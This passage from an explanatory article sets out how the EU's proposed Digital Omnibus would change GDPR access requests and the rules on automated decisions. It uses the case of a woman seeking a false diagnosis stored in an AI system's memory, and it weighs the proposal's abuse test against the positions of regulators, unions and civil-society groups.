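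A short request is better for Ana too. If an assistant adds demands for correction, erasure and compensation, the company may extend the deadline, which the ICO accepts when someone makes several rights requests at once. Drafting the request in an ordinary chat also creates another record of the dispute, perhaps with a second company. The eight questions above need no personal details except the entry itself, which she can add once the text is finished.

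### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon give companies more grounds to refuse access requests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. At present, people don't have to explain why they want their data. In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice held that a patient who wanted dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist was entitled to a free copy, even though that purpose had nothing to do with data protection.

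The Commission's text would let a company refuse a request or charge a fee if someone abuses GDPR rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as quoted by Mondaq. The company would only have to prove the abuse to a "reasonable level". The proposal would also treat overly broad and undifferentiated requests as excessive, which is difficult for anyone asking about AI memory. Ana's first question asks for everything because she doesn't know which stores exist, and she can't be more specific until the company tells her.

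The proposal responds to a real problem. ITPro's *Disgruntled ex-employees are using ‘weaponized’ data subject access requests to pester firms* describes former staff who use requests to pressure employers into financial settlements. Some people offer to withdraw a request for payment, or try to provoke a refusal so they can claim damages. Searching years of records for someone who doesn't want them wastes money, particularly in a small firm, and AI makes such requests easier to write. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though Turki gives no separate figure for access requests.

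The ICO received 15,335 complaints about access requests in 2023, 13.5% more than in the previous year and 45% of all complaints it received. These figures are weaker evidence of abuse by requesters than they may seem, because the complaints came from people who thought an organisation had mishandled their request. They could just as well show that organisations answer badly.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to the trade union movement, examined how four workplace cases would have gone under the proposed rules. All four, including those against Uber and Ola, had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. The researchers concluded that employers could resist more requests by arguing that the worker was collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then need a lawyer to obtain the information they requested.

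The study is a legal thought experiment by an organisation with a clear interest, and four successful cases can't show how often requests would fail. A court might also read "abuse" narrowly, since the Commission's examples involve bad faith. Even so, the concern about Uber is plausible. The company had argued that the drivers were abusing their rights by seeking data for other purposes. The Dutch courts rejected that argument, but it would have been considerably stronger under the Commission's wording. The Commission didn't carry out an impact assessment that could be used to check the study's conclusions.

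The purpose test would also be difficult to apply to Ana. She wants the false diagnosis corrected, which is a data protection purpose on any reading, but she may also want to show it to the insurer that raised her price. She would make the same request for the same sentence in either case, so a company that could refuse it because of the insurer would also prevent her from getting the diagnosis corrected.

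The EU's data protection authorities proposed a better test for abuse. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a clarification of what counts as abuse but wanted it tied to abusive intention. A June draft of the governments' position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would similarly treat a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention. It appears to drop both the lower burden of proof and the rule against broad requests, and it states that repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

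One of the draft's new examples counts a request as abusive if the person intends "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Collecting evidence for a claim shouldn't qualify, since evidence helps a court, but a company facing a lawsuit could still use this wording to argue that it does.

The second change concerns Article 22, on significant automated decisions. A company can rely on the contract exception only if deciding by software alone is necessary for the contract, and an equally effective human alternative can count against it. The Commission wants to make clear that an automated decision can be necessary even if a human could have made it. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec think this would have helped Uber defend its automated fraud checks. It might not have been enough, because the drivers' right to human intervention is a separate safeguard, and Uber hadn't heard the drivers.

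EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. In March, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* noted that the governments' first compromise had removed this change. The June draft again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to such decisions, but it also brings back the new reading of "necessary".

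Negotiations continued after June, so that wording may not be final. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Among other things, Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

The European Parliament is still divided. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the EU's electronic privacy rules. noyb's *Ranking* scores them by their effect on privacy. The centre-right European People's Party scores worst, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left score clearly positive. noyb is campaigning against much of the package, so the scores reflect its own view of what protects privacy. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, the consumer organisation BEUC asks lawmakers to reject the limits on access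 altogether.

EU leaders called for an agreement by the end of 2026, but Parliament doesn't expect to settle its position until February 2027. Final negotiations with the governments can begin only after that. Until a new law applies, Ana can still ask for everything without giving a reason.
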